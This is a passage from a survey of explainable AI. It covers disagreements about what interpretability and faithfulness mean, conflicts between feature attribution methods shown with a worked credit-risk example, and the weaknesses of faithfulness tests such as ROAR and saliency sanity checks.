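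Others have since tried to restore a technical meaning, but they disagree about what it should be. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out the four conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use, including a step-by-step causal chain. Barez and colleagues ask only that researchers engage with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. Under their definition, the age probe could be part of a mechanistic study if somebody altered the activations it picked out and checked whether the score changed. Some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude much of the early work that made the term popular.

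### Disagreement over priorities

People who agree on what the criteria mean can still rank them differently. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys that tested this. In the first, 35 experts on explainable AI each considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or loan assessment. They rated 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for up to six uses of an explanation. In the second, 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets received some training in what the criteria meant, then rated them for five of those uses, with an AI investment adviser as the application.

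The experts' priorities varied with the use, but the survey found no significant difference between the five applications. The table gives some of their average ratings. Liao and colleagues call coverage "completeness" and robustness "stability".

| Criterion | Improving the model | Judging what it can do | Supporting a decision | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
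| Robustness | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.94 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 3.49 |
| Coverage | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Answering follow-up questions | 3.33 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Guiding the next action | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.06 |

Faithfulness scores above 4 in every column, but coverage ranks third of the 12 criteria for auditing and last for supporting a decision. An auditor needs to know about everything that could affect the bank's decisions, including things that made no difference to this applicant. A loan officer handling this applicant's case doesn't need most of that information.

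Experts and crowd workers both put faithfulness first overall, and the survey found no significant difference in how the two groups' priorities changed from one use to another. The crowd workers cared more about explanations tailored to their needs (an average rating of 3.88 against the experts' 3.14) and less about short ones (2.98 against 3.45). Experts who shorten explanations for the public's benefit may therefore be overestimating how much the public values brevity. However, the samples were small, and participants rated descriptions of criteria without using any explanations, so people who said faithfulness matters most may still be unable to recognise an unfaithful explanation.

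Kyrimi and colleagues' medical panel produced a different order. In the second round, 97% rated it important for an explanation to fit its purpose and 94% for it to be comprehensible, compared with 84% for faithfulness. Only 72% said the same of giving causes or of answering "why this and not that?", the features that Woodward and van Fraassen put at the centre of explanation. This was partly because some participants doubted that causal explanations were feasible for models that don't represent causes. The high figures are also partly due to the study's design, because the second round kept only criteria that had done well in the first, and participants didn't have to trade one criterion off against another. Such ratings can show that people want an explanation to be both faithful and easy to understand, but not which they would choose if they couldn't have both.

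Researchers who study network internals also disagree about priorities. According to Barez and colleagues, some put useful safety interventions first, while others want a complete causal account even if it takes far more resources.

### Disagreement over facts

Some apparent disputes about facts are partly about meaning. Many language models use "attention", a set of weights that control how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. In 2019, *Attention is not Explanation* prompted a reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute the length of this dispute to the ambiguity of "faithfulness", because researchers have several tests for it and no single test captures everything they mean by the word. So two people could accept every experimental result and still disagree about whether attention explains anything.

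Barez and colleagues try to prevent this by stating what each method assumes, what claim it supports and how strong that claim is. If disabling one unit in the bank's network raises the refused applicant's score, both sides can accept that result. The claim that the unit belongs to a circuit that handles debts is stronger, and they could keep disagreeing about it until somebody ran more experiments. Practitioners face a similar question of fact whenever two methods give conflicting accounts of the same decision.

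Whether explanations help the people who receive them is also a question of fact, but there is little evidence because there are few user studies. Asking people if they are satisfied won't settle it, because people may accept an explanation that tells them nothing. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Ellen Langer in which people accepted empty statements as reasons if they were phrased like reasons. A better test would be whether refused loan applicants are more likely to get a loan the next time if they receive an explanation.

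### Does the lack of agreement hold the field back?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, building methods before deciding what the methods should achieve, so nobody can compare the results or build on them. They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory lagging behind, and reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress in rising accuracy, whereas explainability has no equivalent measure. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe another problem, duplicated work. Researchers in the older language-model community complained that the newer one was reinventing their tools, and the newer community had often not read the older work.

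Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Social construction of XAI*, reply that a single definition is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage. They compare explainable AI to the early bicycle. Some early models had no brakes because the young men who rode them enjoyed the danger. Other groups wanted different things, and it took many decades for some designs to become standard. Similarly, researchers who work on language often treat an explanation as a text that justifies an answer, while those who work on images may treat it as a heat map. Much of the early work on explainable AI was for developers and data scientists. Ehsan and Riedl think that if the field had fixed its definition then, later work for people without technical training would have had less room to develop.

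The analogy has the same weakness that Moshkovitz and colleagues find in the comparison with deep learning. Cyclists didn't need a definition of "bicycle" to notice which designs threw them over the handlebars, but a refused applicant can't tell from reading a letter whether it is faithful. Bad explanations may therefore survive where bad bicycles didn't. Variety is safer when users can test explanations themselves, for example by following the advice in a counterfactual explanation and applying again.

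The two sides want much the same from individual papers. Ehsan and Riedl ask authors to say who an explanation is for, what those people need and why the chosen kind of explanation meets that need. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for a precise objective tied to a use and an audience, and they don't want a single universal benchmark. In the long run they hope for a formal definition of explanation, which they call the "holy grail", while Ehsan and Riedl would let meanings settle over time. Even with a perfect definition, priorities would still differ, since auditors would want coverage and loan officers would want answers to their follow-up questions.

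## Do different methods give the same answer about the same model?

Explanation methods often give conflicting answers about the same model, even when all of them are working correctly. The invented bank's formula hid this because it only adds and subtracts. Suppose that a second bank gives each applicant a risk score instead:

$$s = 0.6 \times \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3 \times x_3$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 if one credit bureau has a record of missed payments and 0 if it doesn't, $x_2$ is the same for another bureau, and $x_3$ is 1 if the applicant has high debt. Because the formula takes the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, a second record of missed payments doesn't change the score. An applicant with both records and high debt scores 0.9. The baseline is an applicant with none of these, who scores 0.

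We can start by **leaving one feature out**. If we delete the first bureau's record, the second bureau still has one, so the score stays at 0.9 and the first record gets an attribution of 0. The second record gets 0 for the same reason. Deleting the debt lowers the score to 0.6, so debt gets 0.3.

To compute **Shapley values**, we start at the baseline and reveal the features one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. The bureau we reveal earlier adds 0.6, and the other adds nothing. Each bureau is the earlier one in three of the six orders, so each averages 0.3. Debt always adds 0.3.

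We could also **keep only one feature** and set the rest to zero. Either bureau's record alone gives a score of 0.6, and debt alone gives 0.3.

| Method | Bureau 1 | Bureau 2 | Debt | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | How far would the score fall without this feature? |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | How can we share out the whole score? |
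| Keep only one | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | How high would the score be with this feature alone? |

All three answers are correct. An applicant deciding whether to dispute one bureau's record needs the zero, because winning that dispute wouldn't change her score. The 0.6 is useful to someone with a clean history who wants to know what a first missed payment would do. Only the Shapley values satisfy completeness, one of the axioms people use to justify them. You can't tell from any of the three lists that correcting both records would lower the score by 0.6.

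*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces such conflicts to interactions between features. Each bureau's record adds 0.6 on its own, but the two together also add 0.6, so their interaction is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.6. Keeping only one feature ignores the interaction and gives each bureau 0.6. Shapley values add half of the interaction to each bureau's score, which gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Leaving one feature out adds all of it, which gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if methods of these kinds remove features in the same way, only interactions can make them differ.

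Methods can also remove features in different ways. To hide an applicant's debt, we could replace it with the average debt of all applicants or of applicants with the same payment record. The second approach attributes to missed payments some of the effect of the debts that usually accompany them. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

### The disagreement problem

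Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) named and measured these conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work, and used the interviewees' ideas of disagreement to define six measures. Four of these compare the features with the largest attributions in two explanations and give the share that match. For feature agreement, a feature only has to appear in both lists. Rank agreement also requires the same position, sign agreement the same sign, and signed rank agreement both.

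The other two measures compare the order of a whole set of features. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Two correct explanations can have a rank correlation of −1, as in the risk example, where leaving one feature out ranks debt above both bureaus and keeping only one feature ranks it below both.

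Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, to KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and to four gradient methods:

- the plain gradient, which is the slope at the input
- SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over noisy copies of the input
- gradient × input, which multiplies the slope by the feature's value
- Integrated Gradients

For a neural network that predicted the risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. The methods disagreed more about German loan applicants, who were described by 20 features. They disagreed severely about news articles, with rank agreement on the top 11 words below 0.1 for most pairs. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients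 and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of these conflicts can arise even in a simple model. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the plain gradient disagreed with Integrated Gradients. The first bank's formula shows how this can happen. Its slope for income is +1, but the refused applicant's attribution for income is −15 against the average baseline. The slope describes the effect of earning another £1,000, while the attribution describes the effect of her income being below average. Other conflicts may come from errors. The methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, a much simpler model, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder for any method to approximate.

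They also ran an online study in which 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations of the reoffending network. When participants thought a pair disagreed, they said which explanation they would rely on, if either. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In 32% of the reasons, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. In another 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables.

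Fourteen participants had met such conflicts at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb for resolving them, which one participant described as "data scientists picking their favorite algorithm". Five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is small, but the results fit those of Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey.

### Agreement about language models

Some researchers were meanwhile using agreement between methods as a test of explanations. *Attention is not Explanation* argued against attention weights partly because they ranked words differently from other attribution methods. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) checked whether newer attribution methods agreed with one another. They used five datasets and two kinds of language model: DistilBERT, a small transformer (the design behind most current language models),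 and a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions.

The table gives some of their results for film reviews, where the model predicts whether a sentence is positive, and for sentence pairs, where it predicts whether one sentence implies the other. The numbers are Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on the baseline. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively to estimate SHAP's values.

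| Methods compared | DistilBERT, reviews | DistilBERT, sentence pairs | BiLSTM, reviews | BiLSTM, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

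On DistilBERT, the only pairs of methods that agreed even moderately were those in which one method builds on the other, so disagreement with the rest was a poor reason to reject attention. The disagreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP in the bottom row is more worrying. If both estimate the same values, a difference in what they measure can't explain it, and at least one of them must be estimating badly.

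Low correlations can also exaggerate how much methods disagree. In one review, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", but the average rank correlation (τ) was only 0.01 because the methods ordered the other words differently. Someone who wanted to know only the most important word would have seen little disagreement.

Neely and colleagues doubt that there is one ideal explanation, by which they mean a single correct ranking of the words. They argue that a ranking may capture only a small part of the model's behaviour, so several may be equally faithful. For example, when two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which is more important. If the model needs both words to detect the contradiction, removing one word at a time would give each full credit, while keeping only one at a time would give each none. This is the reverse of what happened with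 the two bureaus.

They advise trying several methods and having people judge which explanations fit human intuition. They also plan to test methods on artificial data with a known correct ranking, which is more promising. Human judgment would be reasonable for choosing a plausible explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that it can't identify a faithful one.

Explanation methods also disagree about newer language models. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models answer multiple-choice questions and explain each answer five times. They used LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients to rank the five explanations by how far each drew on the same words as the answer. The two methods picked the same best explanation only about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items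 would agree just as much, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. When they trained models to score better by one method, the gains mostly didn't carry over to the others.

Language models can also write their own attributions and counterfactuals. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests these explanations on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The two kinds of explanation agreed little for ChatGPT-5 and even less for Llama 3.1. They agreed more for Claude 4.6, but closer agreement didn't necessarily make the explanations more effective.

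*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also finds a division into families, this time among 12 methods for tracing a language model's output to the training examples behind it. Methods of the same type, such as those that compare gradients, largely agreed, but methods of different types couldn't replace one another. Even a single method can give conflicting answers when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, identifies the choice of baseline as one cause.

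### What agreement and disagreement can show

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and their other main assumptions. Otherwise it reflects the user's choices. The three explanations of the risk score do share a baseline, and their disagreement shows that the two bureaus' records overlap.

Agreement can mislead for the same reason. If one analyst deletes a bureau's record and another replaces it with a clean one, both will give each bureau an attribution of 0. They might take their agreement as confirmation and conclude that missed payments don't matter, even though missed payments account for two-thirds of the score.

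Agreement between two methods is better evidence when they estimate the same quantity and are unlikely to make the same mistakes. For example, seven features can be present or absent in only 128 combinations, so an analyst can calculate exact Shapley values and check a faster estimate against them. A close match would show that the estimate is accurate, though the applicant may still need something other than Shapley values.

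### Training models so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, tried changing the model instead of the explanation methods. A neural network normally learns by reducing a penalty for wrong predictions. They added a penalty for disagreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{disagreement}}$$

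With $\lambda$ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between those two methods rose from 87% to 96% on unseen housing data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although training used neither method. Accuracy fell (by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset) but stayed above that of a linear model.

To test whether the methods agreed only because their explanations had become meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value to the electricity data. LIME put at least one of these features in its top five for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training, so the explanations hadn't become less informative by this measure. Consensus training did make the networks behave more like linear models, but that wasn't the whole reason for the agreement, because another technique that made networks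 more linear barely increased agreement.

Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable. Changing a model to reach consensus can also change who benefits from it. The second bank could make all three methods agree by adopting the score $0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.3x_3$, for which every method gives each feature 0.3. Our applicant would still score 0.9, but someone with missed payments at only one bureau and no high debt would score 0.3 instead of 0.6. The bank might prefer the new model, but explanations of it wouldn't show why the old model made its decisions.

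Herbinger and colleagues leave the model unchanged and divide its inputs into regions where the methods agree. For the risk score, we could separate applicants with a record at the second bureau from those without one. A record at the first bureau never changes the score in the first group and always adds 0.6 in the second, so all three methods agree within each group. This describes the model well, but we would now compare our applicant only with people who also have a record at the second bureau, so her attributions couldn't show how much that record matters.

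### Averaging the explanations

Another proposal is to combine the conflicting explanations into one. In the risk example, averaging the three lists gives 0.3 for each feature, which happens to match the Shapley values. But an applicant who wants to know whether to dispute one bureau's record would now get 0.3 when the right answer is 0.

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) defends averaging on the ground that a combined result is never worse than the average of its parts. For squared errors, this is true if every method is estimating the same target $t$:

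$$(\bar{\phi} - t)^2 \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\phi_j - t)^2$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution from method $j$, and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average over $m$ methods. Averaging can therefore reduce noise when the attributions estimate the same quantity, such as when researchers average one method's results over retrained copies of a model. When the methods estimate different quantities, there is no shared $t$ and the guarantee doesn't apply.

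People who average explanations from different methods also have to choose how to average them. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models* first puts every method's attributions on the same scale, so that methods with larger numbers don't dominate. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages rankings instead and penalises features when the methods disagree about their sign. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, compared six ways of combining explanations on four artificial datasets, each with three or four relevant features among 20 to 75. The ordinary mean found nearly all the relevant features. Average rankings succeeded in only 2 of 20 tests, and the harmonic mean, which can't handle zero or negative attributions, always failed.

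Banegas-Luna and colleagues got the best results from their own formula for combining explanations, which gives less weight to inaccurate models and uncertain predictions. But they judged success by whether the combined explanation recovered the rule behind the data, which isn't necessarily the rule a model learned. On one dataset, their formula found all four relevant features even though a poor model explained only about half of the variation in the output, and they credit this to the formula's penalty for bad models. If that model had failed to learn one of the four features, a faithful explanation of it would have left that feature out.

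*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) combines feature attribution methods using weights chosen by optimisation. The combinations outperformed the individual methods in experiments, but choosing the weights this way requires first deciding how to measure the quality of an explanation.

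## Do the tests of faithfulness agree with one another?

When explanation methods conflict, we need a way to tell which explanations are faithful. Researchers have proposed many tests for this. Most of them change the input, run the model again and check whether the output changes as we would expect from the explanation. But the tests conflict too, and sometimes disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

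*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three existing tests. All three use a score $s$ that increases with the model's support for the output in question, such as the second bank's risk score.

Infidelity applies to feature attributions:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

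Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a random change that we subtract from the input $x$. The attributions predict that the score will fall by $\phi^\top I$, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

The other two tests apply to a rationale $R$:

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}) \qquad\qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

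Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when we keep only the features in $R$. Despite the name, lower is better, because a good rationale should support the output on its own. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when we remove the features in $R$. Higher is better, because the output should depend on those features.

The second bank's formula was $0.6 \times \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3 \times x_3$. Our applicant has high debt and missed payments on record at both bureaus, so she scores 0.9. The table gives the results of both tests for several rationales.

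| Rationale | Score with only these features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Debt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Both bureaus | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bureau 1 and debt | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the rationale can include only one feature, bureau 1 scores better than debt on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The tests still conflict when it can include two, because "bureau 1 and debt" scores best on sufficiency while "both bureaus" scores best on comprehensiveness. A rationale that includes every feature does as well as possible on both tests, but it doesn't show the applicant which features mattered.

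Even a single test can favour a different method when its settings change. If we calculate infidelity by removing one feature at a time, the leave-one-out attributions (0, 0 and 0.3) get a perfect 0, while the Shapley values get 0.06. If we remove all three features at once, the Shapley values get 0 and the leave-one-out attributions get 0.36. Each method gets a perfect score when the test repeats a calculation that the method is guaranteed to get right. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that tests that hide parts of the input may favour LIME in this way, because they work so much like it.

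### Three choices inside every test

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. They prove that this is true of any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their proof uses a model with four features that gives the input a score of 20. The rationale tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, use the two features with the highest attributions.

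| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet it does worst on both of the other tests because its top two features are valuable only in combination with the rest. Removing the first feature lowers the model's score by 12 points, but with only the first two features, the model scores just 1. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

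To locate the source of such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues write every test in the same form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $\Sigma$ stands for three choices the test's designer makes. The comparisons ($\nu$) are the altered inputs to try, the assessment ($\ell$) determines what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation ($\mathcal{A}$) combines the results into one number. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight tests in this form and sort them into three groups.

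| Group | Test | How the test alters the input | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Makes random changes | The attributions predict the change in score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Sets random groups of features to the baseline | Groups with larger total attributions cause larger drops |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Removes the rationale | The score drops a lot |
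| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Replaces the top-ranked features, a few more at each step | The average drop is large |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Perturbs the top-ranked features | The score changes a lot in either direction |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Keeps only the rationale | The score stays high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Restores the top-ranked features to a blurred image, a few more at each step | The average score is high |
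| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Perturbs everything except the top-ranked features | The score hardly changes in either direction |

Faithfulness correlation combines its results by calculating a correlation, and the other seven tests take an average.

A small difference between two tests can make them disagree about an explanation. Suppose the bank also subtracted 0.2 from every homeowner's risk score. An explanation of a homeowner's high score that named home ownership would gain credit under PGI, because altering that fact changes the score, but lose credit under comprehensiveness, because removing it raises the score.

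### One requirement, several, or one badly measured?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement that is only partly specified. A faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but an attribution or a rationale doesn't make clear which claim that is. "Bureau 1" might mean that this record alone is enough for most of the applicant's score, which is true, or that her score depends on this record, which is false because the other bureau has one too. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness tests the second. On this view, the choice between the tests depends on what the explanation is for, and Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants.

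Alternatively, researchers may have different concepts of faithfulness, just as people have different concepts of fairness. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight tests use the same kind of evidence, the model's scores on the original input and on altered ones. But this is partly because of how they chose the tests. Their framework excludes tests that retrain the model, and it doesn't cover tests of whether an explanation matches the steps inside a network. People who disagree about whether a decision tree can be faithful to a network that reaches the same answers by different steps seem to have different concepts. So the argument is convincing for tests that compare outputs, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses the word "faithfulness" means the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

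The tests might instead all measure the same quantity, some of them badly. Shanklin and colleagues reply that their framework reproduces each test's rankings exactly, so the tests must differ in what they define and not in how well they calculate it. This isn't decisive, since a mercury thermometer measures a length and an electrical one measures a resistance, yet both can indicate temperature. The risk score is better evidence that the tests don't all measure the same quantity. We know its whole formula and can do every calculation exactly, so there is no measurement error. Two working thermometers should agree, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness still disagree here, and we can prove that they sometimes will.

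Tests of real networks may also have measurement problems. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked several tests with statistics that psychologists use to judge whether a questionnaire is reliable. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes and explained its outputs with four attribution methods. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network.

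They first checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order for every photograph. Krippendorff's alpha measures this consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any test was 0.48. Some of this inconsistency could reflect real differences between the methods, since one might work better for frogs and another for ships.

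The conflicts between tests are harder to explain away. Tomsett and colleagues compared AOPC with a test that correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel alone. For the four attribution methods, the correlation between the two tests' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. They also ran AOPC in reverse, replacing the least important pixels first and giving better scores for smaller drops. This reversed the ranking of the methods, and the edge detector ranked first. It had treated large patches of plain colour as unimportant, and replacing them with an average colour removed little information.

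Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one network, so their results show that these tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several tests and reporting where the results differ. This is more informative than averaging the results, which would hide that each test checks a different claim.

### The problem of unnatural inputs

Tests that remove features create inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network may misclassify a photograph with most of its pixels blanked out just because it looks unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), using an image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68%. When they blanked out 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new copy of the network, trained on pictures with the same share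 of pixels missing, reached 63.53%. Most of the fall was therefore due to the unfamiliar pictures rather than the lost information.

Their solution was ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which removes from every picture the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new network on the results and measures how far accuracy falls. They checked it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a deliberately wrong ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which would have counted in favour of the wrong ranking. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

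The drawback is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. Suppose two credit bureaus always hold identical records and a bank's network uses only the first bureau's. An explanation that identifies those records as important is faithful. But if we delete them and retrain, the new network can be just as accurate using the second bureau's records, which would make the first bureau's appear unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed. They suggest removing different amounts of information and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

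ROAR can also give an explanation a better score for reasons unrelated to how well it describes the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heat maps from several methods. Blurring a map doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The likely reason is that blurring makes ROAR remove pixels in solid blocks, whereas a network can often fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels. On photographs of birds, a retrained network was 71% accurate after half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% accurate after a random rectangle of the same area was removed, although neither choice of pixels depended on the network.

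Song and colleagues also prove with a small example that a map can get a better ROAR result after losing all its information about the model. Suppose the correct label always equals the first of two features, and a map shows which of the two a model relies on. When the map points to the second feature, ROAR removes that feature, and the label is still easy to predict from the first. A map that always points to the first feature will do better, even though it is the same for every model.

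Other researchers have tried to avoid retraining by choosing better replacements, or baselines, for the missing pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods with 11 baselines in *Back to the Baseline*. They used the deletion test, which removes the top-ranked pixels first and rates a method higher the faster the model's score falls. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline.

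They prove that this can happen even for a model that only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the weight times the feature's value, so the best methods for this version of the test include gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output by the weight times the noise, whatever the feature's value, so the best methods for that version are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

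The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of its score came from highly unnatural images. Picard and colleagues found that existing baselines either leave too much information in the picture or make it too unnatural. Filling the removed area with realistic content can also fail. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, image-generating software may replace the snow with more snow, and the test won't detect that the snow mattered. Picard and colleagues instead construct a baseline image that carries as little information as possible for the network, by making activations near the network's end close to zero. This reduces the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image natural, but doesn't eliminate it.

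*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several other attempted repairs. One, ROAD, fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining the model. Its developers found that the shape of the removed area can itself reveal what was in the picture. However, Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

The same difficulty arises inside a network. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) points out that deleting a concept from a network's activations may not remove it completely, and may produce activations that no real input would cause. Dishonest developers can also exploit unnatural inputs. The paper cites an attack that changed how a model responded to unnatural inputs to hide the model's reliance on undesirable features when it processed real inputs.

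### Scrambling the model instead

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a heat map can't explain what a network has learned if the map looks the same after that learning is erased. In one check, they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. In the other, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise the answers.

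The plain gradient passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which uses slopes in a late layer to highlight regions of the picture. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps when the parameters were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its attributions changed completely, but the outline of the object remained visible, so someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

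Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures may have caused some of these failures. If a picture contains a single handwritten digit on a blank background, a good explanation of either the trained network or the random one might highlight the digit. They therefore built tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. Guided Backprop now passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Since the plain gradient passed too, Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the check may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

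Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a direct conflict between the two kinds of test. Guided Backprop did badly when they scrambled the network but clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when they blurred parts of the picture. They give two reasons for the conflict:

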